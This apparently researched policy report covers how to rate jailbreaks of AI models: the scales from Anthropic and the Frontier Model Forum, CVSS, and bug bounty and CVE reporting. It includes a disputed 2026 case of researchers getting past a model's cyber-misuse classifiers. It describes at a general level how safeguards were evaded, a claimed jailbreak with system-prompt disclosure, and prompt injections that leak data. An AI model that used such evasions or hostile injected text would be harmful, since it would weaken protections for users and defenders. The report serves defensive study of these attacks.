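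On Anthropic's scale, capability gain is 4 because the model gives even experts something new and misuse would have severe consequences. Breadth is high because the prompt works for very different tasks, and ease of weaponisation is high because the prompt works immediately. Discoverability is 0 because finding the prompt took a long search and the researcher has kept it secret.

On the Forum's scale, capability gain is 3, because the prompt leaves the model about as capable as it would be without safeguards. Scope is also 3, because finding flaws and writing malware are unrelated tasks. Ease of deployment is 3 and ease of discovery is 0.

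The table shows how the ratings change if someone later posts the prompt online, and if free tools become able to do the same work.

| Situation | Anthropic's scale | The Forum's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Only the researcher and the company know the prompt | Gain 4, breadth and ease high, discoverability 0 | 3, 3, 3, 0 |
| Someone posts it online | All four high: CJS-4 | 3, 3, 3, 3: critical |
| Free tools can do the same | Gain 0: CJS-0 | Gain 0: left to ordinary policies |

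While the prompt is secret, it gets no points for discoverability on either scale. On the Forum's scale, its severity is still at the maximum, and the high capability gain should keep the final rating from falling far. Anthropic's scale doesn't automatically limit the drop, but a reviewer could raise the level if the model had already found a critical flaw in common software. Under either scale, the company has to rate the jailbreak again if the prompt leaks.

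How a rating treats capability gain matters most when a weak jailbreak is widely available. On the Forum's components, a public prompt that is slightly better than existing tools at every kind of attack might score 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. A secret method that gives expert help on a few similar tasks but takes great skill to use might score 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4. Adding the components therefore makes the public prompt look far more severe.

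The Forum corrects for this by using capability gain to limit the rating in both directions. Anthropic's scale limits the rating only when capability gain is 0, so the public prompt keeps its high total. A reviewer can raise the secret method's rating but can't lower the public prompt's.

Anthropic's approach has merit because a small advantage for 10,000 attackers could do more harm than a large one for a single expert. The Forum's approach is better for spotting the rare jailbreak that could cause a disaster. An owner can keep both kinds of information by recording the four scores as well as the final rating.

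### Why CVSS fits badly

CVSS scores software flaws from 0 to 10 by combining how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw that damages none of these three scores 0, however easy it is to exploit.

Strictly applied, CVSS would give a score of 0 to a jailbreak that gets a model to write ransomware, because the output damages nothing on the developer's systems. A scorer could instead count the damage to the ransomware's victims, but that depends on who they are and how well they have protected their computers, which the scorer can't know.

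CVSS base scores also don't depend on what other tools attackers have. Log4Shell received the maximum score of 10 in 2021 and still has it. A fixed score makes sense for the flaw itself, since an unpatched server is still easy to attack, but less sense for a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, because any attacker can now run a scanner instead.

Copying CVSS too closely would also copy its weaknesses. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was equivalent to choosing at random. One reason is that the score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Security teams can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber says EPSS can help an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the work.

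Neither jailbreak scale has a component for whether attackers are already using the technique. Discoverability comes closest, but attackers may ignore a public technique or already be using a secret one. The owner of a hosted model can search its logs for signs of use. A CJS-2 jailbreak that hundreds of suspicious accounts have used may deserve a faster response than a CJS-3 jailbreak that only its finder has tried.

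### A baseline that moves

If severity is rated against existing tools, a jailbreak's score can fall while the model, the guardrail and the dangerous output stay the same. The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic both accept this. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. Anthropic argues that if many available models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

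That argument works well for finding flaws, because defenders can use the results. It is much weaker for ransomware, which has little defensive use, even though blocking it on one model may not stop a determined attacker. For requests of this kind, zero capability gain justifies responding less urgently, but it doesn't justify leaving the evasion unfixed.

The moving baseline has a more serious problem when the other "existing tools" are also jailbroken AI models. FAR.AI warns in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. By that reasoning, jailbreaking a well-protected model gives an attacker little extra capability if a rival's model has the same abilities and is easy to jailbreak.

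Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and each model has a known jailbreak. Each jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other three models, so its capability gain is zero and no company treats its own as urgent. But if all four companies fixed their jailbreaks, attackers would lose the capability altogether.

Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could be read to include a rival's jailbroken model. A better rule would exclude any tool that is dangerous only because someone has evaded its safeguards. The four companies would then compare their models with scanners, freely downloadable models without effective safeguards, and whatever rivals allow openly. This rule would overstate how much one company's fix achieves when its rivals do nothing, but every company would still have a reason to fix evasions.

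A rating also needs a date and the names of the tools the reviewer used for comparison. Without them, someone who reads "CJS-0" two years later can't tell whether the jailbreak was always trivial or became trivial when other models improved. If an important tool leaves the market, a reviewer may need to raise the score.

### Measuring capability gain

The Forum acknowledged in February 2026 that setting clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk is "inherently difficult", partly because people keep finding new flaws and patching old ones. Consulting experts doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would affect the risk in one attack scenario. They then discussed their disagreements and gave a second round of estimates, but their confidence still varied greatly.

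The study covered nine scenarios. Its researchers also used language models to produce estimates, and one expert checked these for implausible values. A company that has just received a report can't easily repeat even the human part of the study for every finding. It will often have to assign a score within days, based on a small test and its own staff's judgement.

A tester can make that judgement easier to check by giving the same tasks to the best existing tools, the jailbroken model and a version of the model without safeguards. If B, J and U are the numbers of tasks they complete, the share of the model's extra capability that the jailbreak releases is

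(J − B) / (U − B).

Suppose the existing tools complete 20 of 50 tasks and the model without safeguards completes 40. If the jailbroken model completes 35, the jailbreak has released 15 of the 20 extra tasks, or 75%. If it completes 22, the jailbreak has released 10%, but in a test this small the difference from the existing tools could easily be chance. If the model without safeguards does no better than the existing tools, the formula gives no useful answer because there is no capability gain to release.

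Neither scale uses this formula, but it shows how their top scores differ. The Forum's top score compares J with U. Anthropic's also depends on whether the results would help an expert and how severe the consequences would be. The formula doesn't account for severity because it counts every task equally. If the only extra task the jailbroken model completes is finding a vulnerability as serious as Log4Shell, a share of 5% would badly understate the severity of the evasion.

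Comparing J with U also helps reviewers avoid assuming that a jailbreak gives access to a model's full ability. Some evasions sharply reduce the accuracy of the answers, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4. A reviewer who scores capability gain from the model's normal performance may overrate such a jailbreak.

The handler may already have run tests that help with the other three scores. Trying the technique on many requests provides evidence of breadth. The success rate per attempt helps score ease of weaponisation, because a method that works on the first try takes less skill and patience than one that fails 50 times. If nobody has published the technique, the effort needed to find it helps score discoverability.

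### Harms outside the scales

Anthropic designed its scale for cyber jailbreaks, and the Forum's version 1.0 covers the same field. Neither is suitable for rating help with biological weapons. Raters could still compare that help with existing tools, but scanners and exploit frameworks would be the wrong baseline, and both scales describe breadth in terms of cyberattacks.

A different scale covers more subjects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF), which gives a technique a score from 0 to 10:

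10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F).

V is the share of tested companies whose models the technique defeats, M is the share of tested models it defeats, and R is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt it. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations among the subjects it covers. F, fidelity, measures how much of the prohibited content the model produces.

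The formula has no term for capability gain. A technique that gets every model to repeat prohibited but widely available information could score 10. A technique that works on one model out of ten, from one company out of five, and on a single subject would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.30), or 3.65, even with perfect fidelity. The third term is R, which 0DIN sets to 0 when a technique can't be adapted. The second technique might still be far more dangerous if that one model is the most capable. JEF is useful for showing how widely a technique works, but an owner needs other evidence to judge how much harm it could cause.

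A prompt injection attacker may need no expert help from the model. If a hostile email gets an assistant to send out a customer's files, it makes little sense to ask whether a scanner could have given the attacker the same skill. CVSS or Microsoft's severity ratings for AI suit such a case better.

The severity of an evasion also depends on where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique creates very different risks in a customer service chatbot and in a model that can control a company's live systems. It recommends adding the model's permissions, its access to data and the likely consequences to any jailbreak scale. OWASP is developing a possible alternative, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It covers AI flaws more broadly and focuses first on agents, and it was at version 0.8 when Resilient Cyber described it.

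A general scale can't account for every customer's permissions. As with the classifiers that Mindgard tested, the developer can rate the technique, and each customer can add the consequences in their own application. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip the second step, as many did with CVSS.

### Who assigns the rating

Both scales come from companies whose products they will rate. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own scoring system for vulnerabilities, and suggests moving the work to OWASP or another body with wider membership. Its author helped found AIVSS, so also has an interest in this recommendation. The founding members of AIVSS include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and US government agencies, so it would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

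Anthropic and the Forum have partly answered this criticism by inviting comments from outsiders. Anthropic also lets researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. The rule against lowering a provisional level prevents a company from calculating a high score and then finding reasons to reduce it. But the company still assigns the score for capability gain, and a 0 there ends the rating. An independent reviewer would be most useful for checking that score, and would need access to the test results and the list of comparison tools.

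Having two similar scales could also cause confusion. A capability gain of 3 is the maximum on the Forum's scale but one below the maximum on Anthropic's, and CJS-3 means something else. Tom's Hardware calls the two proposals "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic helped found the Forum, but it found no confirmation that Anthropic had worked on the Forum's framework. A single scale would be easier for outsiders to use, and the Forum's has the advantage of applying across companies from the start.

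No government appears to have adopted either scale. Anthropic wants its scale to help developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, and says government feedback has contributed to the draft. Officials have a good reason to wait, because the Forum itself advises against relying on version 1.0.

Governments also have reason to be careful about letting a single score trigger action. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for fixing flaws in federal systems with a decision process that considers more of the circumstances, according to Resilient Cyber. A rule that restricted any model with a CJS-4 jailbreak would depend on scores that experts may dispute. The evasion that led to the US restrictions in June had no agreed rating, and CNAS (2026), a US think tank, described its severity as still contested two weeks after the government acted.

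## A disputed case: the Claude Fable 5 evasion of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By that Friday night nobody could use it, because the US government had learned of a way past its guardrail and placed the model under export controls. Anthropic, the government and outside experts agree on the main events of that week but disagree about whether the evasion gave an attacker anything useful. The evidence that would settle the question isn't public.

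### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. It sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers meant to stop users from accessing the model's strongest hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped the company attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

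On Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

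Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, without giving details of the threat. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received the letter imposing the controls, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

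On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The remarks ITPro quotes don't establish whether the evasion was as dangerous as officials had first believed.

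### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon's report isn't public. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused their direct request. They then got its help another way and, in several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that test whether a patch works.

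On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it added that, in one case in Amazon's report, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The earlier omission may be innocent, since the company was still working out what the government had seen, but it matters because code that exploits a flaw is closer to an attack than a description of the flaw is.

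Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration could be the same thing. A script that checks a patch often has to trigger the original flaw, so defenders and attackers can both use it. Whether these scripts would have helped an attacker depends on details known only to people who have read the report.

### The government's reading

Anthropic told the White House that the evasion was simple and that other models could produce the same results. Officials were unconvinced and maintained that the evasion unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). One official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other companies' models a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

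That reasoning works if the evasion gave access to most of what Mythos 5 can do. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that someone could remove the guardrails. That conclusion is broad enough to describe either a technique that unlocks one kind of task or a universal jailbreak. The case for emergency controls is much stronger if the jailbreak was universal.

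David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, objected mainly to how Anthropic had responded. He wrote on 13 June that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the evasion or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also said that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a way to operate such a weapon must be serious.

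Sacks has a point that a guardrail failure could be very serious, because Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public over its hacking abilities and then sold the same underlying model behind a guardrail. But his argument assumes that the evasion made those abilities available, which is disputed.

His charge that Anthropic refused to act is harder to judge. The order came within a day of Amazon's call, and Anthropic announced its retrained classifier 18 days later, so withdrawing the model was probably the only complete fix available that Friday. Anthropic's statement that evening confirms that it opposed withdrawing the model over what it considered a narrow evasion. Outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic had to prepare a fix, because it isn't publicly clear when Amazon first told it about the finding.

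The administration may have had other reasons too. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report, based on an unnamed source, that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. US Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision, given the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Sacks denied any link to earlier disputes. Because the government may have had several motives, the force of its response is poor evidence of how serious the evasion was.

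### Anthropic's reading

Anthropic argues that the evasion was narrow (it unlocked one specific behaviour) and that the behaviour was routine defensive work. The company places the case within the safety margin built into its classifiers.

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with less capable models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also reports that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that other public models could, without any bypass, find the flaws it had seen. The absence of a bypass matters because a comparison with other jailbroken models would provide little evidence of what an attacker gained.

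This is the most specific evidence any of the parties has published. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while its newest product was off the market, and its account doesn't give the number of attempts or the number of false leads an expert would have had to rule out.

Anthropic also argued that if every company had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop. This argument is about what governments should do, and it could be right even if this evasion was more serious than Anthropic believes.

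### The outside reviewers

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed any guardrail. She argued that they had asked for ordinary defensive help, which any AI model that can fix software must be able to give. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

Her view carries weight because she had read the report and has long experience in the field. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, and she sits on an advisory committee to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and one expert's reading can't replace publishing the report.

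Her claim that there was no bypass is also hard to reconcile with her own account. If Fable 5 refused the direct request and then helped with much the same work, the researchers got past a safeguard. The safeguard may have been too strict, but that would mean the evasion was harmless, not that it didn't happen.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The signatories, who included security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026), argued that other leading models had the same issue. Nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

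The letter is good evidence that defenders wanted the model back, but much weaker evidence about the evasion, because Moussouris says that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. According to SC Media, the signatories also described models like Mythos as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. If the signatories are right, even a complete failure of Fable 5's guardrail would give attackers fairly little, but if Anthropic is right, a complete failure would be dangerous, and Anthropic's defence depends on the June failure having been partial.

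### Pliny's separate claim

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release. Pliny published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and what was allegedly the model's system prompt. The claim concerned different outputs from those in Amazon's report, so it can't show how broad Amazon's technique was.

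Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. It said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

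If Anthropic is right, Pliny may have jailbroken the model in the usual sense without evading the guardrail. Anthropic says this was not a true jailbreak, but it uses a stricter definition that requires meaningful help with a high-risk activity. The outputs that didn't come from Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8, which answers when the classifiers block a request. If so, the guardrail worked. Revealing the system prompt is not evidence of evasion, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts. SecurityWeek's account includes no independent check of the outputs, so Pliny's claim remains disputed.

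### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies to that specific technique, and Anthropic's announcement gives no result for an adaptive attacker who reworks it to get past the classifier.

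Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the department had restricted the model over the failure of safeguards that its own testers rated highly.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said at launch that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any switch to Opus 4.8, and it already expected to block some harmless requests. The same measurement after 1 July would give customers a rough idea of how much the fix increased these switches.

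In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that blocking the technique hinders defenders, because routine coding and debugging is their daily work. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and have to accept the weaker model's answer. In June she had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only weaken the model for defence. Anthropic's figures suggest that a classifier can block the technique, contrary to her prediction, but that doing so inconveniences legitimate users, as she expected.

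The new classifier probably does little to stop people from finding the flaws in Amazon's report, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic's own tests, can find the same flaws. The classifier is therefore useful mainly if the technique could also have got Fable 5 to do something that Opus 4.8 can't.

### Classifying the evasion

Several of the facts needed to classify the evasion come only from people with a stake in the answer, and others are missing.

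| Question | Public or undisputed | Known only from an interested party | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the guardrail promise? | Anthropic said that its classifiers would stop misuse, but that some jailbreaks would succeed | Anthropic's statement that this case fell within its safety margin | The miss rate Anthropic accepted at launch |
| What followed? | Fable 5 helped to find software flaws | Anthropic's view that the flaws were minor; officials' view that the threat was serious | Amazon's report; whether anyone else used the technique before the suspension |
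| How broad was it? | It worked on more than one flaw | Anthropic's description of it as narrow; the NSA's reported conclusion | The range of requests tried and the success rate |
| What did an attacker gain? | No published independent test | Anthropic's comparison with weaker models | Results on flaws that weaker models can't find |

In a launch announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the classifiers would detect potential misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and prevent Fable 5 from responding. It also warned that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and it had other safeguards, including refusal training, monitoring and a requirement to keep customer data for 30 days. Anthropic therefore presented the classifiers as one layer of defense. Its customers and the government could still reasonably have seen the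 safeguards as a boundary, because Anthropic says they are why Fable 5 offers no unique offensive capabilities.

After the model's return, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block. It puts finding flaws that other models can also find in a low-risk category and expects many such requests to get through, but it intends to block exploit development. By that standard, it is unremarkable that the guardrail missed the requests that found known flaws, but it seems the guardrail should have stopped the exploit demonstration. Anthropic described the whole episode as routine defensive work, which fits finding the flaws better than demonstrating the exploit. However, the list describes how the classifiers were meant to behave in July, and the rules may have been different on 9 June.

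None of the parties has reported an attack that used the technique. Anthropic could have searched its records for other uses of the technique, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days and the company keeps the data for 30 days. Its 30 June account doesn't mention such a search.

The technique worked on several flaws, so it would score above zero for breadth on Anthropic's severity scale. No public evidence shows that it also worked for malware or any other prohibited use. Anthropic's description of it as narrow is plausible, but a tester would have to try it on many kinds of requests to confirm this.

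*Capability gain.* The comparison with weaker models shows that an attacker gained little or nothing from the particular results in Amazon's report, but not how much the technique could have produced at most. Testing with known and planted flaws lets researchers check each answer. But if weak models can find all of the flaws, the test can't distinguish a jailbreak that releases a little of Fable 5's ability from one that releases all of it.

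The missing test would use software flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, and check whether the technique gets Fable 5 to find them with its original classifiers in place. It might, because a request to examine code can look the same whether the flaw is easy or hard to find, so a guardrail that misses one such request may miss the other. An output classifier could still detect the difference from the answer.

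On Anthropic's scale, a capability gain of zero makes the evasion CJS-0, whatever its other scores. If the technique could find flaws that other tools can't, the rating could be far higher, because the technique was easy to use and soon became easy to obtain, when Kahn (2026) published it in Fortune on 15 June. The dispute between Anthropic and the government is therefore mostly about capability gain.

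A judgement error probably caused the evasion, since Anthropic addressed it by training a better classifier. No one has reported a software defect, and the evasion didn't expose another customer's data, so there is no sign of an application vulnerability.

On the public evidence, the evasion is best classified as an expected miss, though with low confidence. Anthropic had warned of narrow jailbreaks, and the reported results gave attackers almost nothing new. Confidence is low because Anthropic hasn't published the error rate it accepted, and because the guardrail let through a kind of exploit demonstration that Anthropic says it blocks. Anthropic was still right to train the new classifier, because the technique was public by the time Fable 5 returned, and without a fix anyone could have repeated the evasion.

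The government may have had stronger evidence than it released. If the NSA got Fable 5 to find serious flaws that no other available model could find, the evasion was a serious safeguard failure, and Anthropic's comparison missed the most important part. Officials could have reported that result without revealing the technique or the flaws.

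## Where to report an evasion and whether it gets an identifier

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached government officials by phone, and Anthropic launched a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model only when it announced the model's return. People who find an evasion now have more places to report it. But the large AI companies have separate channels for security flaws and jailbreaks, and staff may close a report sent to the wrong one without judging how serious it is.

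The company that receives a report decides whether to accept and reward it. An organisation that assigns CVE identifiers, which may be the same company, decides whether the problem gets an entry in the public catalogue. The criteria for the two decisions differ, so a universal jailbreak can earn its finder $35,000 and never become public, while a flaw that makes a chatbot reveal its system prompt can get a CVE.

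### What the bounty programmes pay for

OpenAI's security bounty on Bugcrowd pays for flaws in its software and services. As of November 2025, the bounty excluded jailbreaks because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report them through a feedback form instead. A problem with a model's prompts or answers qualified for the bounty only if it had a security impact that OpenAI could verify directly.

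This reasoning is about how hard a problem is to fix, so it doesn't show that jailbreaks are harmless. Some apparent jailbreaks have ordinary causes. In one case, a software error let extra text through after Anthropic's classifier had flagged an answer. This looked like a universal jailbreak, but engineers could correct the error directly. A reporter who can show a cause like that has a much better case for the security programme than one who sends only the forbidden answer.

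In March, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm without meeting the criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, for reports that describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear mitigations.

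The 50% rule makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works 10% of the time will probably succeed at least once in ten independent attempts, and sending ten hostile emails costs almost nothing. A small test can also put an injection on the wrong side of the 50% threshold. An injection with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten trials, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding in at least 50 of 100. A reporter whose attack has a success rate near 50% should run about 100 trials and report the failures too.

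A prompt injection report about Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, is eligible for payment only if it demonstrates a concrete security impact, such as access to another customer's data or an unauthorised action that skips a required confirmation. GitHub already knows that hostile text can influence Copilot's output, so it doesn't pay for reports that show only that. For example, Copilot's agent is supposed to read the repository (a project's store of code) that a developer assigns it to. A report becomes eligible if the agent reaches a secret or another repository outside its assignment, or if its changes reach protected code without the required review.

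GitHub's test gives reporters something definite to demonstrate, but it relies heavily on users to check what Copilot proposes. If hostile text leads Copilot to suggest a harmful change and a developer accepts it, GitHub attributes the outcome to the developer's decision. But the developer may have relied on Copilot's description of the change, which the same hostile text could have influenced.

Google also looks for harm to a victim or to its own systems. According to SecurityWeek, its AI reward programme covers attacks that modify a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval or extract a model's parameters. It doesn't reward jailbreaks or prompt injections in themselves, and Google asks people to report problems with a model's content through the product. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also excluded harmful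 uses that other tools already made possible, such as finding a software flaw that public analysis tools could find. Google therefore used a form of capability gain to decide what to pay for, more than a year before Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum published their severity scales.

Anthropic sorts jailbreak reports by subject. It excludes all jailbreaks from its security bounty and asks people to email them to a separate address. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. The programme for Fable 5 accepts potential cyber jailbreaks, and Anthropic has promised a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

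OpenAI also pays for some jailbreaks through private programmes. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offers $25,000 for the first prompt that gets answers to all five of the programme's biology questions, more than three times the top reward in the public Safety Bug Bounty. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its public programme may therefore still consider the worst ones very serious.

| Finding | Where to send it | What the reporter should show |
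|---|---|---|
| An injection makes an agent leak a user's data | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, or the GitHub or Google bounty for their products | The data that leaked and, for OpenAI, a success rate of at least 50% |
| A universal jailbreak gets answers about biological weapons | Anthropic's or OpenAI's restricted biology programme | Detailed answers to the programme's own questions |
| A jailbreak gets hacking help from Fable 5 | Anthropic's HackerOne programme for the model | What the model did and how other tools compare |
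| A narrow jailbreak on another subject | OpenAI's feedback form or Anthropic's email address | Enough detail for staff to repeat it |
| A software error stops a guardrail from working | The company's security bounty | The cause and its effect on security |

People have the least incentive to report evasions in the fourth row, because neither company promises payment for these reports. A jailbreak that reliably gets a chatbot to help with fraud could be a serious safeguard failure, but its finder may receive no more than an acknowledgement. Some finders will post their jailbreaks online instead, where attackers can use them at once.

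### When the finder may publish

In its security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks them only to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. In its biology programme, however, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to discuss any jailbreak outside the programme, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's biology programme also has a non-disclosure agreement, which covers every prompt, answer and finding.

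Keeping a working universal jailbreak secret makes sense because anyone who sees it can repeat it with almost no effort. The case for secrecy is weaker once the company has fixed the problem. The same method may work on a rival's model, but a participant in Anthropic's programme would need permission to warn the rival. Publishing only the subject, the date and the success rate would let other developers know to test their own guardrails without giving attackers the method.

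Some findings go to governments instead of the public. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to notify US officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response, and take part in a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Officials would then learn of a problem before a crisis, but customers might never hear of it.

### Who decides whether an evasion gets a CVE

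CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE identifiers, each within a defined scope. The CVE Program gives the first chance to assign an identifier to the CNA whose scope fits best, which is often the product's supplier. If the supplier has no CNA of its own, MITRE can assign an identifier as a last resort.

What happens after a refusal depends on whether the problem is already public:

- If it is public and the supplier refuses, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organisation that oversees CNAs must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, another CNA has to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours.
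- If it is not public and the supplier decides there is no vulnerability, the reporter has to go through a dispute process.
- If it is not public and the supplier accepts that there is a vulnerability but won't assign an identifier, the reporter can ask a CNA of last resort to do it.

A reporter who publishes early can therefore force a decision within days, while one who keeps the evasion secret has to dispute the supplier's verdict. This incentive is unfortunate for guardrails, because publishing a working evasion makes it more dangerous. Publishing also doesn't guarantee an identifier, since the overseeing organisation may agree with the supplier.

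CNAs have wide discretion in judging whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the product violated an explicit or implicit security policy or claim, and how much harm could follow. In unusual cases they should consult others, and if they still can't decide, they should assign an identifier so that people can refer to the problem. Anyone can dispute the result, and CNAs and the programme's secretariat can mark a published record as disputed, with an explanation.

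Minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, record a disagreement about how to settle these disputes. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision, and others preferred to show both sides on the record and let users judge. Showing both sides would suit a case like Fable 5, where the parties disagreed about the consequences and customers had different amounts to lose.

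### How OpenAI uses its discretion

OpenAI is the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. Its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour or content. OpenAI will generally assign CVEs for vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not for problems on its own servers. It won't assign them for defence-in-depth fixes.

Each exclusion has a practical basis. When OpenAI repairs its own server, users usually have nothing to install. But under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA must not refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology, such as cloud services or artificial intelligence. The rules also recommend disclosing a vulnerability and assigning an identifier if it could cause significant harm, even if nobody outside the company has to act. OpenAI can follow that advice because its exclusions apply only "generally."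 EchoLeak received a CVE although Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers. Without an exception, a similar leak at OpenAI could go unrecorded.

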